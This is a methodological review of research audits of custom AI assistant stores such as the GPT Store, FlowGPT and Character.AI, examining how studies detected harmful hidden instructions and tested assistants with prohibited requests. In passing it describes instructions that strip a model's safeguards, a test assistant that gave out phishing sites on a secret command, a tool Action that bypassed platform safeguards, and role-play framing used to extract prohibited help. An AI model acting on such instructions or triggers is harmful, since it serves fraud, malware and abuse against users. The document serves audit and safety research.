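Hou and colleagues sort problem assistants into three classes that can overlap. Assistants with "abusive potential" show an inconsistency but no clear sign of malicious intent: the description does not match the instructions, an Action collects data that the privacy policy does not cover, or the builder's website has a bad reputation. Assistants with "malicious intent" have harmful content in their instructions. Assistants with "backdoors" carry out harmful tasks on request.

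The last two names are too strong. Nobody examined what the builders intended, and a backdoor normally means a concealed way into a system, but the researchers only asked these assistants for prohibited help. "Exploitable weakness" would be a better name for the third class.

| Check | What it flagged | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Description against instructions | 15,414 of 44,549 assistants | About 7% false positives |
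| Action against privacy policy | 1,688 of 5,767 Actions | None reported |
| Harmful content, by language model | 23,505 of 57,317 assistants | 12.43% false positives, 2.37% false negatives |
| Harmful content, by word list | 23,985 of 57,317 assistants | 14.29% false positives, 2.89% false negatives |
| Harmful content, both methods agreeing | 15,996 of 57,317 assistants | 92.51% correct in a sample of 374 |

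### When a description does not fit

The researchers used Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, to compare each assistant's description with its instructions. They asked it for a consistency score from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly aligned), with a reason, based on whether the texts were relevant to each other, agreed in their details and described the same task. They counted any score below 0.6 as an inconsistency.

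About a third of the assistants (34.6%) fell below that threshold. The share was highest on Poe, at 52.85%, followed by FlowGPT (33.59%), the GPT Store (30.40%) and Character.AI (16.17%). The GPT Store figure covers only 12,234 assistants, about half of those whose instructions the team had obtained, and the paper does not explain what happened to the others.

The 7% error rate is also ambiguous. If it means the model wrongly flagged 7% of the matching pairs, roughly 2,200 of the 15,414 flagged pairs are mistakes. If it means 7% of the flagged pairs were wrong, about 1,100 are mistakes. Hou and colleagues give no rate for the mismatches the model missed.

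A description can correctly receive a low score without being misleading. Descriptions are usually short advertisements, and the model marked assistants down when their descriptions left out details that were in the instructions. Builders have an honest reason to be brief, because a rival who knows how an assistant works can copy it. *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, by Xie, Hou and colleagues, studies such imitations.

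A FlowGPT assistant called "New AI" is an example of the mismatches this comparison can catch. Its description, "hello im is a xarin is very good", states no task. Its instructions set up a character, Xarin, who "has to accept harmful/dangerous requests", including requests for ransomware.

It is less clear that the description deceives anyone, because it is uninformative rather than false. The people most likely to want Xarin are looking for an assistant without safeguards, so the builder may have meant the vague wording for the store's reviewers, or may just have written carelessly.

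Another FlowGPT assistant, "my personal AI assistant", comes closer to deceit. Its builder described it as "the most secure AI source" and put complete code for spreading viruses into its instructions. At the other extreme, "Book Summary" is described as summarising books and answering questions about them, but its instructions consist only of the word "hello". The builder probably never finished it, and the base model may well summarise books without instructions. All three are mismatches by the paper's measure.

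To establish deceit, an auditor would have to show that a description makes a false promise and that the builder gains when users believe it. The consistency score measures neither. Hou and colleagues created a clear case with TaskMaster, a test assistant that they published in the GPT Store and later deleted. It appeared to ordinary users as a task manager, but anyone who typed a specific command received addresses of phishing sites from its knowledge files. In the paper's chart of reasons for low scores, only about 20 of some 16,000 entries fall under malicious intent. Hou and colleagues say that the model was checking for inconsistency, not malice, so this count is also a poor estimate of deceit.

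A mismatch is some evidence of harmful instructions. The team classed the instructions of 56.97% of the mismatched assistants as harmful, compared with 27.91% of all the assistants whose instructions they read. Differences between the stores explain only part of this gap. If the mismatched assistants in each store had had harmful instructions at that store's overall rate, the figure would have been about 35%. The rest of the gap could come from concealment, or from builders of adult role-play who only hint at the content on the public page and put the explicit scene in the instructions.

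### Actions and builders' websites

To check data collection, the researchers extracted 32 types of sensitive data, such as email addresses and locations, from the specifications of 5,767 Actions. They compared these with privacy policies, using the automated tool Polisis to analyse the policies. They concluded that 29.27% of the Actions collected sensitive data that the policies did not declare, affecting 1,366 assistants.

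Besides omitting an error rate, the paper is inconsistent about which policies it used. The method description refers to the stores' own policies, but the results refer to the individual assistants' policies. Some of the matches also look doubtful. The US National Park Service's Action tops the list of over-collectors for terms that include "passport", "longitude" and "photo". In a service about parks, those words could easily refer to a souvenir stamp book, a park's location and a picture of it.

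The result for builders' websites is even less certain. Of 7,623 domains that builders displayed as their names, 677 were marked malicious or suspicious on VirusTotal, a service that combines many security scanners. Google Safe Browsing, which lists unsafe sites, flagged none of them. Builders with a marked domain had published 4,264 assistants, of which 106 (2.49%) had harmful instructions. Hou and colleagues infer that a domain's reputation reveals little about an assistant. But nearly all of these builders were in the GPT Store, where the team rarely had instructions to inspect. The paper does not report how many of the 4,264 assistants they could check, so the real rate may be far higher.

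### Looking for harmful content in instructions

The word list, which the researchers call ToxicDict, has 31,783 entries in eight languages. They took terms from the stores' policies and from public lists of offensive words, then had GPT-4o add more and translate them. The 14 categories include hate, violence, sexual content, gambling, politics and links. An assistant failed if its instructions contained at least two of the words.

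Like the word-matching that GPTracker's team rejected, a word list does not distinguish an order from a prohibition, so a careful builder who writes "never produce violent or explicit content" has used two suspicious words. To catch such cases, Hou and colleagues also had Llama3-8B read the instructions and score them from 0 to 1 in each of 14 categories. To improve the model, they supplied hand-labelled examples for some of the instructions it had failed to score. They added up the scores and flagged every total of 0.6 or more, so several low scores could together be enough.

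Both methods flagged 15,996 assistants, which the paper counts as having malicious intent. Another 15,498 were flagged by only one method. The paper's error rates do not quite fit these numbers. Taken at face value, they imply around 19,000 harmful assistants, of which both methods should have flagged at least 18,000. The rates are probably rough, perhaps because they come from a small or unrepresentative sample.

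A bigger problem is what counted as harmful. The most frequent words in the results include "violent" (7,581 assistants), "intimate" (7,257), "fight" (5,039) and "love" (3,680), which are as common in fiction as in abuse. FlowGPT supplied 13,562 of the 15,996 assistants, or 85%, and permits adult content as long as builders label it. Hou and colleagues read the instructions of 11,462 assistants with that label and classed 77.86% of them as malicious, or about 8,900, which is more than half of the total for all six stores. By labelling these assistants, the builders had told users and the store what they were offering.

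In the GPT Store the rate was 3.19%, or about 730 assistants. This is still roughly 12 times the share GPTracker found in listings. The word list covers profanity, politics and other matters that GPTracker left out or defined more narrowly, so the difference is not a measure of hidden misuse.

Knowledge files had an even higher rate, but the evidence is much weaker. The researchers identified 192,714 files attached to GPT Store assistants but could download only 559, all CSV files. They report malicious content in 198 of these (35.42%). Because they do not separate word-list matches from virus warnings, the figure does not show that any file contained working malware.

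### From 31,494 candidates to 616

For the final stage, the researchers started with a larger group, all 31,494 assistants that had failed either method. They searched these for 232 keywords connected with five kinds of harmful task and tested the matching assistants by talking to them. The paper does not give the number of matches, so the share that failed the test is unknown.

Hou and colleagues wrote five plain requests for each kind of task, without any tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. If an assistant refused, they asked again, up to three times. They checked whether any code it produced was valid and worked in an isolated environment, and three volunteers judged whether its messages were believable. They counted 616 assistants as able to carry out harmful tasks: 198 for malware, 172 for attacks that overload a service, 171 for disinformation, 47 for data theft and 28 for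 phishing.

Those five numbers add up to 616, so each assistant appears under only one task. But the paper also gives scores for ten randomly chosen assistants, and all ten complied with at least some of the phishing requests. If those ten are typical, far more than 28 assistants could help with phishing. The breakdown may reflect the keywords that led to each assistant being tested, though the paper does not say so.

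The 616 make up 1.96% of the candidates. Because the keyword search had removed an unknown number before any testing, this percentage does not estimate the rate across the stores or measure how often the candidates misbehave. The team also did not run the same requests on the base models for comparison. They acknowledge that ordinary assistants can also give harmful help when their base model has weak safeguards, but do not examine that problem.

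### From a harmful word to harmful behaviour

The paper's abstract states that the 15,996 assistants "generated harmful content", but the detectors analysed only text that builders had written. The later conversations covered cybercrime and disinformation, so they did not test the sexual and violent role-play that dominates the count.

Instructions can produce the behaviour they describe. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing such instructions, cites a Shanghai court that sent two developers to prison. The court found that they had written instructions to bypass the ethical limits of their companion app, which then produced prohibited content at scale for profit. Investigators in that case had both the instructions and the output. Instructions alone are weaker evidence of how an assistant behaves. Even among the ten assistants with published scores, all selected from those that had failed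 the conversation test, one refused every request for malware, data theft and service attacks.

Conversely, an assistant can do harm without any harmful words in its instructions. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested two Character.AI characters, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, chosen carefully because openly toxic characters could have inflated the results. Simulated users with nine personalities took them through 25 scenarios, and 35.7% of the 1,586 exchanges included a harmful response. A scan for alarming words could easily have missed both characters. However, two characters cannot represent a store with millions, and the study's definition of harm covers far more than obeying a criminal request.

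Such a scan would also miss a shop's assistant with politely worded instructions to steer worried customers towards the most expensive product. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) addresses this situation, in which an assistant's owner gives it a goal that works against its users. The study treats detection as classifying assistants by their answers alone, using a controlled set of 15 models. A similar approach could be useful for Cici and for the great majority of GPT Store assistants, whose instructions Hou and colleagues never obtained.

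Zhang, Cui and colleagues gathered more direct evidence by testing 199 popular assistants on four platforms for a paper at the NDSS security symposium. Of these, 17 (8.5%) carried out malicious tasks when asked in plain terms. The team chose assistants by popularity rather than by suspicious words, so their figure is a better guide than the 616 to what users are likely to encounter.

### What separates the stores

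Hou and colleagues found harmful instructions in 54.28% of the FlowGPT assistants whose instructions they could read, 25.78% on Character.AI, 20.32% on Poe, 3.19% in the GPT Store and none on Coze. These figures do not reliably rank the stores from worst to best, because the researchers applied one word list to stores with different rules, and the instructions they could see were filtered differently in each store.

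The team also found that the stores' rules were uneven. All six stores had terms of service, but FlowGPT and Character.AI had only basic guidelines for builders, and Coze and Cici had none. FlowGPT's privacy policy was incomplete. Coze let builders add outside services from its plugin store without providing those services' privacy policies, so an outside auditor had no policies to compare.

The paper's table also lists zeros for both Coze and Cici, but for different reasons. Cici's is zero because there were no instructions to examine, while on Coze the team had 1,491 sets of instructions and flagged none. This may be because Coze helps builders by generating instructions automatically, or because the few builders willing to publish theirs had nothing to hide. FlowGPT looks worst partly because it lets outsiders see more than the other stores do.

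In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2025) gathered about 3 million characters between July 2024 and January 2025. Only 4% had a definition, the long field in which a builder can specify a character in detail. Most builders relied on the greeting, an opening message that users see and that also guides the model. Characters that rely on the greeting have little or no hidden text to compare with the public page.

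Lee and Joseph linked about a quarter of the characters to existing fictional worlds or fan communities and found recurring themes such as toxic relationships and arranged marriages. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), which covers 5.76 million characters, reports that builders deliberately created intimate scenes with unequal power and sometimes explicit violence. Many of the words that Hou and colleagues treated as signs of malice are therefore normal in this genre. The builders are not disguising the content, although it may still harm some users, particularly young ones.

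More than half of the 469 characters that Hou and colleagues flagged had over 5,000 interactions, and one had nearly 32 million, while the median character in Lee and Joseph's collection had 373. Character.AI's search engine may explain part of the difference if it shows popular characters first. In November 2025, after both teams had collected their data, the company barred minors from open-ended chat.

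## Testing assistants by asking them for prohibited help

To find out what users get from an assistant, an auditor has to ask it for something prohibited and read the answer, because the listing shows only what the builder promises and the hidden instructions show only what the builder asked for. David Rodriguez, a researcher at the Technical University of Madrid, said in a press statement that the aim is to observe what an assistant does when somebody uses it. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, quoted the statement in June 2026.

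Rodriguez's team wrote new questions for 782 assistants, and 58.7% of the assistants gave at least one answer that the team's LLM judge classified as a violation. The GPTracker researchers clicked the conversation starters of 1,314 assistants that they had already identified as misused. Both teams used language models as judges, so their results depend on how well those models apply OpenAI's rules.

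### From a search word to a verdict

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues ran the audit reported in *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025) in late November and early December 2024. They released the paper in February 2025 and revised it that December. It has since appeared in the July 2026 volume of the journal *Array*.

A program that controlled a web browser searched the GPT Store for five words in each of three areas and clicked "See more" up to five times to load more results. In under 25 minutes it found 821 assistants. Nineteen had no description, 13 ran into server errors and seven were not fully evaluated, which left 782.

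GPT-4o then read each assistant's description and wrote questions to suit it, each openly asking for help that one of OpenAI's rules prohibits. The browser program sent five of them to the assistant and saved the answers. GPT-4o also acted as the LLM judge, comparing each answer with a longer version of the rule that the researchers had prepared and giving a verdict with a reason. An assistant passed only if all five of its answers passed, so one that wrote a single essay and refused the other four requests got the same label as one that complied with all five.

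| Area | Search words | OpenAI's rule at the time, in short | Assistants that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic | girlfriend, boyfriend, romantic, relationship, sex | No GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship" | 98.0% |
| Academic | academic, homework, assignment, exam, research | No deceiving others, including academic dishonesty | About two thirds |
| Cybersecurity | hacker, hacking, cybersecurity, code, coding | No compromising other people's privacy, for example by collecting passwords or monitoring people without authorisation | 7.4% |
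| All | | | 58.7% (459 of 782) |

Academic assistants mostly failed by doing the student's work, such as writing whole essays or answering exam questions. One of the most popular assistants in the study wrote a complete university-level essay on request, but its builder advertised it only for searching and summarising documents, so reading the listing would not have revealed a violation. The builder may have contributed little to this behaviour, since the base models got the same verdict as the custom assistants on the same questions about 93% of the time.

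The romantic assistants included virtual partners and coaches that advise on love and sex. "Candy - Flirty AI Girlfriend", which had over 1,000 chats, declared its love when asked to, then added a link to more "AI girlfriends" on another website. The coaches that failed had between 10,000 and 25,000 chats, while the virtual partners typically had around 1,000.

In cybersecurity, a few words in the question could change the result. One assistant helped with monitoring tools when the request mentioned network administration. It refused when the request said the people being monitored had not agreed, but helped when the request didn't mention consent. Whether it passed depended on which version GPT-4o wrote.

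Popularity had almost no connection with compliance. Rodriguez and colleagues measured the relationship with Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether assistants that rank high on one quantity also tend to rank high on another. The correlation was 0.072 (p = 0.0167), which is unlikely to be pure chance but is too weak to help a platform decide which assistants to check first. Combining the three areas may have hidden stronger links within one of them, though it could not have hidden much among the romantic assistants, because nearly all of them failed.

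### Why 58.7% is not a rate for the store

The researchers chose search words that were likely to lead to violations, so the 58.7% figure does not apply to the store as a whole. It is an average of three very different rates, weighted by how many assistants each search returned. A sample with more virtual girlfriends and fewer coding assistants would have produced a higher figure.

The sample also contains only the assistants that the store's search engine ranked highest, about 55 per search word. It therefore reasonably reflects what someone searching for homework help would have found in late 2024, but poorly represents the several hundred thousand assistants ranked lower.

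The 7.4% figure for cybersecurity measures violations of a privacy rule, so it does not show how many assistants would help write a virus. The team's longer version of the rule covers spyware, phishing and the collection of passwords, but does not mention ransomware or other destructive software. The sample also includes ordinary programming helpers, because search words such as "code" and "coding" bring them up.

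In the earlier test by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, a similar share of assistants (8.5% of 199 popular ones) carried out malicious tasks on request. But the tasks, platforms and choice of assistants were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence. It seems clear that the high overall rate in Rodriguez and colleagues' study comes from romance and schoolwork rather than help with crime.

### Readers agreed on plain requests and split on disguised ones

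The question-writing program can also produce indirect questions, which the researchers call "deceptive". These put a request inside a story or role-play, such as asking about exam cheating as material for a novel. The researchers left them out of the main study, mainly because people could not agree on how to judge the answers.

Three of the researchers had independently labelled 30 question-and-answer pairs from 13 assistants. Half of the questions were direct and half were indirect. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

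alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the readers disagreed more often than chance would predict. If two readers labelling at random would disagree on half of the pairs, then actual disagreement on 9% of them gives an alpha of 0.82. Disagreement on 44% gives 0.12. The team's results were close to those two values, at 0.826 for the direct questions and 0.126 for the indirect ones.

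Alpha is stricter than the simple percentage of agreement that GPTracker reports for its listings, because alpha corrects for chance. When nearly all items belong in one class, two careless readers can agree on most of them by choosing that class every time.

The disagreement over indirect questions is understandable. A novelist may have a good reason to ask how a character cheats in an exam, but a reader who sees only the text cannot tell whether a novelist wrote it. More practice with the rules might not have helped, because readers lacked information about the user.

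Fifteen pairs of each kind is a small sample. In the February version of the paper, which used eight of each, alpha was exactly 1 for the direct questions and −0.149 for the indirect ones. The larger sample also showed a contrast between direct and indirect questions, but the exact values changed considerably.

Rodriguez and colleagues give two more reasons for leaving out the indirect questions. Asking five questions instead of the program's usual ten let them test twice as many assistants in the same time. In preliminary tests, adding indirect questions also never changed the verdict on an assistant that had passed the direct ones. The second reason is weak because nobody could check the judge's verdicts on indirect questions.

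Leaving them out made the test easier to pass than real use, because someone determined to get prohibited help will rephrase a request after a refusal or work towards it over several messages. For this reason, Rodriguez and colleagues describe their violation rates as a lower bound. The rates are a lower bound only if the judge rarely flagged acceptable responses as violations and the longer rules mean the same as OpenAI's.

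### Forty answers to check the judge

To measure the judge's accuracy, the team compared its verdicts with human labels for 40 answers to direct questions. Three researchers had labelled the first 15 during the agreement test, and one of them labelled the other 25. The judge's verdicts matched the human labels for 39 of the 40 answers (97.5%).

The judge scored well, but on only 40 answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 99.6%, so the judge could be wrong as often as once in eight answers or as rarely as once in 250. This range may be too narrow, because it assumes that the answers were independent, and several came from the same assistant.

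Rodriguez and colleagues defend the sample size by citing earlier studies and the central limit theorem, which describes when averages from repeated samples start to follow a bell curve. The theorem does not make an estimate from 40 answers more precise, and it is of little use for an error rate based on a single mistake.

The judge may have either flagged an acceptable answer or missed a bad one. The paper's precision of 97.6% and recall of 97.5% don't show which, because they are averages over the compliant and non-compliant answers, weighted by the size of each group.

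The check also covers only the study's three areas. The researchers chose them partly because they knew academic work and cybersecurity well and found romantic answers easy to judge. They note that assistants for medicine, finance or law would need specialists to label the answers. *MedGPT-Audit* applies conversation tests to medical assistants and checks the answers for factual accuracy as well as policy compliance, which matters because an assistant can follow every store rule and still give a patient wrong information.

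### Five chances to fail

A judge's small error rate grows when one bad answer is enough to fail an assistant. If the judge wrongly flags an acceptable answer with probability p, and its errors are independent, an assistant that gives five acceptable answers fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁵

If the one mistake in the 40 answers was a false alarm, the estimate of p would be 2.5%, and about 12% of fully compliant assistants would fail at that rate. With p at the lower or upper end of its confidence interval, 2% or 50% would fail.

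Missed violations lower the share of assistants that fail, but usually by less than false alarms raise it. A single false alarm is enough to fail an assistant that did nothing wrong, while an assistant that gives three bad answers passes only if the judge misses all three.

This problem affects the three areas very differently. False alarms alone could produce a 98% failure rate only if the judge flagged more than half of all acceptable answers. For the academic assistants, it would have had to flag about one in five. Both rates are well above the error rate in the check, so random mistakes cannot explain those results.

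In cybersecurity, however, a false-alarm rate of 1.5% per answer would be enough to produce the whole 7.4% failure rate. Some of those failures were real, since Rodriguez and colleagues describe them in detail, but the true rate could still be well below 7.4%. The judge's false-alarm rate on acceptable answers in this area also cannot have been much higher than 1.5%, or more assistants would have failed.

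The judge's errors may not have been independent, either. The browser program saved each assistant's answers together and then deleted "the conversation", which suggests that all five questions went into the same chat. If so, an early answer could have influenced later ones. If the errors were concentrated in a few assistants, the judge would have wrongly failed fewer than 12% of the compliant ones.

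The number of questions affects the failure rate even with a perfect judge. An assistant that gives a bad answer to one question in ten would fail a five-question test 41% of the time and a ten-question test 65% of the time. Two audits that ask different numbers of questions can therefore report very different failure rates for identical assistants. The share of bad answers among all 3,910 that the team collected would not have this problem.

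### Rules that ChatGPT filled in

The judge used an expanded version of OpenAI's published rules. When the researchers first tried to label answers themselves, they found the published rules too short and ambiguous to apply consistently. In the February version of the paper, they describe asking ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, to expand each rule with explanations and examples. They reasoned that an OpenAI product was the most plausible stand-in for the company's own view.

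OpenAI trained the model to follow safety guidelines, but that is weak evidence that the model's decision in a particular case would match that of the company's reviewers. In the December version, Rodriguez and colleagues describe the expanded rules as faithful to the spirit of the originals and accept that OpenAI has the final say.

GPT-4o expanded the rules, wrote the questions and judged the answers, and many of the assistants probably ran on it too. If it misunderstood a rule, the mistake could have affected both the questions and the verdicts. The 40 labelled answers would not have revealed this, because the human readers also used the expanded rules. The check shows that the judge applied those rules much as a person would, but not that OpenAI would agree with them.

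The expanded version of the academic rule, for example, forbids writing essays for students and answering homework "meant to be completed by the student alone", but allows outlines, explanations and corrections to a draft. Many universities would set roughly the same limits. But an assistant often cannot tell whether the person asking for an essay is a student or a teacher who wants a sample to mark in class.

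The expanded romance rule is further from the original. OpenAI banned assistants "dedicated" to romantic companionship, which is a rule about an assistant's purpose, but the test judged single answers. Under the expanded rule, permitted assistants give neutral advice on dating and relationships and avoid "terms of endearment". A relationship coach that declares its love once, at a tester's request, breaks this rule, even though it is hard to call that coach dedicated to companionship.

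The 98.0% figure is therefore probably too high as a measure of how many assistants broke OpenAI's rule. How much too high depends on how many of the assistants that failed were coaches, and on what they said. Judging whether an assistant is dedicated to something requires looking at its name, description and conversation starters, so for this rule a listing is better evidence than an answer. OpenAI's current policy no longer contains the rule, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

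Testing by conversation works better for the academic and privacy rules, which concern what an assistant helps someone do. The auditor's question still has to supply the context. If it does not mention consent, the judge has to decide whether the assistant should have asked about it.

### Ten dollars and ten days

Rodriguez and colleagues paid $10.06 to use GPT-4o in the audit, or about 1.3 cents per assistant. Writing the questions cost $3.99 and judging the answers cost $6.07. They estimate that having a human moderator in Britain spend five minutes on each assistant would cost about $1.25 per assistant in wages, roughly a hundred times as much. The $10.06 excludes the ChatGPT subscription, the researchers' time and the computing power that OpenAI used to produce the assistants' answers.

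At the same price, writing questions and judging answers for all 755,297 assistants in GPTracker's collection would cost less than $10,000, so money is not what stops outsiders from testing the whole store.

The main obstacle is the limit on messages. OpenAI allowed a paying user 50 messages every three hours, so one account would have needed nearly ten days to send the 3,910 questions. Sending five questions to each of the 755,297 assistants would take one account about 26 years. Shen and colleagues, whose accounts could send 40 messages every three hours, estimated that even one question per assistant would take four to six years, which is consistent with using a single account. Their four accounts would have needed about a year and a half, and many of the assistants would have changed by then.

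OpenAI is not bound by its own limits, so it could run such tests on the entire store. The Madrid team argues that platforms should do this continuously, including after publication. But if almost every assistant followed the policies and the test wrongly failed 12% of those, the platform would have about 90,000 false alarms, which would take 7,500 hours to clear at five minutes each. A platform would do better to use the test to choose which assistants people should review, and to ask more questions before removing any.

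Outside auditors also face a legal problem. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that their automated browsing broke OpenAI's terms of service. They argue that the public benefit justified it, because OpenAI offers no official way for a program to access custom GPTs. They kept to the message limits and left the browsing program out of their public release, though other researchers can ask for it.

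*Unsafe by design*, a larger audit by Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, studied security and privacy risks in custom GPTs. Ogundoyin describes the data as covering 14,904 assistants and seven threats, including role-play attacks and phishing content. A role-play attack tests how well an assistant resists manipulation, so its success rate is not comparable with the results of plain requests.

### Clicking the builders' own examples

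Shen and colleagues tested whether assistants that openly advertise a prohibited purpose actually serve it. They used a Chrome extension to open each assistant's page and send its conversation starters. Of their 2,051 misused assistants, 737 had no starters and so were not tested. The other 1,314 produced 4,579 conversations.

Auditors who test an assistant with its builder's own conversation starters can't be accused of setting a trap, because any user could send the same words with one click. But some starters don't ask for anything prohibited. A betting adviser might have one about how odds work, and a good answer to it would break no rule.

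Shen and colleagues therefore recorded two results for each conversation. One language model decided whether the assistant had answered or refused, and another rated how harmful the response was, from 1 (least) to 5 (most). Both judges were versions of GPT-4. As with the listings, they ran each judge three times and averaged the results. Averaging does not correct a mistake that a judge makes every time, and they do not report comparing the judges' decisions with those of human readers.

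The extension also recorded the structured messages, hidden from users, that ChatGPT exchanges with its tools, so the researchers could sort the conversations by the tools used. The assistant used no tools in 3,366 conversations and only OpenAI's built-in tools, such as web browsing or image generation, in 1,160. In 49, it used only an outside service connected through an Action. Four conversations involved both kinds, too few for the researchers to analyse.

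The table gives the share of starters that the assistants answered, followed by the average harm score.

| Scenario | Answered, no tools | Answered, built-in tools | Answered, outside services | Harm, no tools | Harm, built-in tools | Harm, outside services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal Activity | 77.19% | 82.15% | 100.00% | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.07 |
| Hate Speech | 46.24% | 46.88% | – | 3.53 | 3.14 | – |
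| Malware | 83.62% | 90.00% | – | 3.35 | 3.51 | – |
| Physical Harm | 72.87% | 76.47% | – | 3.64 | 3.73 | – |
| Economic Harm | 77.02% | 92.35% | 64.29% | 4.08 | 4.56 | 4.33 |
| Fraud | 58.75% | 72.03% | 66.67% | 3.24 | 3.66 | 3.26 |
| Pornography | 77.54% | 79.49% | 100.00% | 3.27 | 3.43 | 4.85 |
| Political Lobbying | 81.58% | 80.65% | – | 4.32 | 4.26 | – |
| Privacy Violation | 57.81% | 66.67% | – | 3.47 | 2.65 | – |
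| Government Decision | 93.75% | – | – | 2.94 | – | – |

Most of these assistants provided the prohibited help they advertised. Without any tools, they answered most of their conversation starters in every scenario except Hate Speech, where they answered fewer than half.

An assistant can answer a request without violating policy. The Government Decision scenario has the highest answer rate, 93.75%. It also has the lowest harm score among the conversations without tools. Several of its eight assistants appear to help people with immigration law, and the model had little reason to refuse.

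The harm scores are hard to interpret as a measure of danger. Responses about political campaigns scored 4.32 on average and responses about malware 3.35, although working malware can do far more damage than a campaign leaflet. Perhaps the judge gave high scores to answers that did everything the starter asked for, and lower ones to malware answers that were vague or incomplete. It is safer to use the scores to compare responses within a scenario than to rank the scenarios.

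### Whether tools made assistants more willing

Shen and colleagues conclude that misused assistants are more likely to answer when they use tools, especially outside services. In their summary, they highlight an average increase of 22.81% in the Illegal Activity scenario. The increase is from 77.19% to 100%, which is 22.81 percentage points, or almost 30% in relative terms.

That 100% must come from few conversations, because only 49 in the whole study used outside services alone. Those 49 came from 22 assistants across four scenarios. The 64.29% for Economic Harm equals nine out of 14, so at least 14 of the 49 probably belong to that scenario. That leaves at most 35 for Illegal Activity, Fraud and Pornography together, unless the researchers counted some conversations under more than one scenario.

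If the Illegal Activity category had ten conversations and the true answer rate were still 77.19%, the assistants would answer all ten by chance about once in 13 tries. Chance would be a much less likely explanation for 20 answers out of 20, but conversations with the same assistant tend to turn out alike, so 20 of them would provide less information than one conversation with each of 20 assistants.

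The results for assistants that used outside services were also mixed. In Economic Harm, these assistants answered less often than those without tools. Shen and colleagues looked at the conversations and found that failed connections were the main reason for the poorer results in Economic Harm and Fraud, so a low answer rate can reflect technical faults as well as refusals. In Illegal Activity, where the answer rate was highest, the average harm score fell from 3.32 to 3.07.

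The comparison for built-in tools is more reliable, with 1,160 conversations. Assistants that used these tools answered more often in eight of the nine scenarios with data, but the harm score was higher in only five.

Even so, the tools may not have caused the difference. The researchers grouped conversations by whether the assistant used a tool, not by whether the builder had switched one on. Refusing a request at once doesn't require a tool, so these refusals count as conversations without tools. This lowers the answer rate for that group even if access to tools has no effect on whether the model refuses. A fair test would send the same starters to the same assistant with its tools on and then off, but only the builder or OpenAI could arrange this.

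The same way of counting affects another figure in the paper. Shen and colleagues write that 79.91% of the misused assistants work without tools, but that share covers the 1,050 assistants that had at least one conversation without a tool. Some of them used tools in other conversations, so the shares for the four groups add up to more than 100%.

The most convincing evidence that outside services matter comes from a single assistant, whose name begins with "FANZA". It connected to DMM, a Japanese website that sells adult videos and is accessible only from Japan. The assistant's Action fetched the site's material and displayed it in the chat, bypassing both the regional restriction and OpenAI's safeguards. The base model did not have to write anything explicit, so its training to refuse such requests gave little protection.

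## Whether violations come from the custom assistant or the underlying model

Rodriguez and colleagues repeated their questions on ChatGPT without any builder's instructions to see whether the custom assistants were responsible for the violations. If plain ChatGPT writes a student's essay on request, the builder of an essay-writing assistant has added little, and removing the assistant would barely inconvenience a student who wants to cheat. They conclude that most violations come from the base model. This conclusion holds up reasonably well for what the assistants are willing to write, but much less well for what builders designed them to do.

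### The same questions without the builder

The researchers sent each assistant's set of five questions to both GPT-4 and GPT-4o in ChatGPT. As before, one bad answer was enough to fail a set. After platform errors and failed runs, 688 of the 782 sets remained for comparison.

| Result for a set of questions | Compared with GPT-4 | Compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT and base model both failed | 348 | 348 |
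| Both passed | 292 | 290 |
| Only the custom GPT failed | 34 | 34 |
| Only the base model failed | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 688 | 688 |

The custom GPTs and GPT-4 both failed 348 sets. The custom GPTs failed another 34 that GPT-4 passed, and GPT-4 failed another 14 that the custom GPTs passed. The overall failure rate was therefore 2.9 percentage points higher for the custom GPTs, at 55.5% (382 sets) against 52.6% (362 sets). For GPT-4o, the difference was 2.6 points. GPT-4 got the same verdict as the custom GPT on 93% of the sets, whereas unrelated verdicts with these failure rates would match only about half the time.

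The evidence that customisation changed any verdicts comes from the 48 sets where the custom GPT and GPT-4 differed. Only the custom GPT failed in 34 of these, and only GPT-4 failed in the other 14. The 348 shared failures count equally towards both totals, so the custom GPTs had 20 more failures overall. If customisation made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 34 to 14 would occur about 0.6% of the time. For the comparison with GPT-4o, which split 34 to 16, the figure is 1.5%. Customisation therefore probably raised the failure rate, by between 1 and 5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

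Some of the 48 disagreements are presumably noise, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. Rodriguez and colleagues do not report testing the same custom GPT twice, which would have shown how often a verdict changes between runs. Customisation may also have made some assistants stricter. A tutor whose builder tells it never to give a finished answer could pass where plain ChatGPT fails. The 20 extra failures are a net figure, with any such improvements already subtracted.

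### The sets that dropped out

The 94 sets that the researchers could not run again came disproportionately from assistants that had failed the full audit. Of the 459 assistants that failed, only 382 appear in the comparison, so the other 77 account for 82% of the missing sets. Random errors would have removed about 55 failures. The errors may have been concentrated in one area, such as romance, where nearly every assistant failed.

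If GPT-4 had passed all 94 missing sets, the difference between custom GPTs and the base model would grow from 2.9 to 12.4 points, so the effect of customisation may not be small. Even then, GPT-4 would share 348 of the 459 failures, or 76%, so the claim that the base model fails on most of the same sets holds despite the missing data.

### What a matching verdict can hide

A custom assistant and its base model can both fail even if their answers differ. A virtual girlfriend that declares its love in all five answers fails, and so does a base model that does so once. The comparison can therefore miss assistants that break a rule far more often than plain ChatGPT does. Rodriguez and colleagues write that customisation tends to amplify what the base model already does. This may well be true, but to measure it they would have to compare the number of bad answers in each set.

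The questions also affect the comparison, because each set suited one assistant's description and so carried part of the builder's design to the base model. This is a fair way to find out what the hidden instructions, files and tools add to an answer, but it leaves out the builder's influence on what people ask. For example, a custom assistant can show a button inviting users to flirt, which someone who opens ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet would not see.

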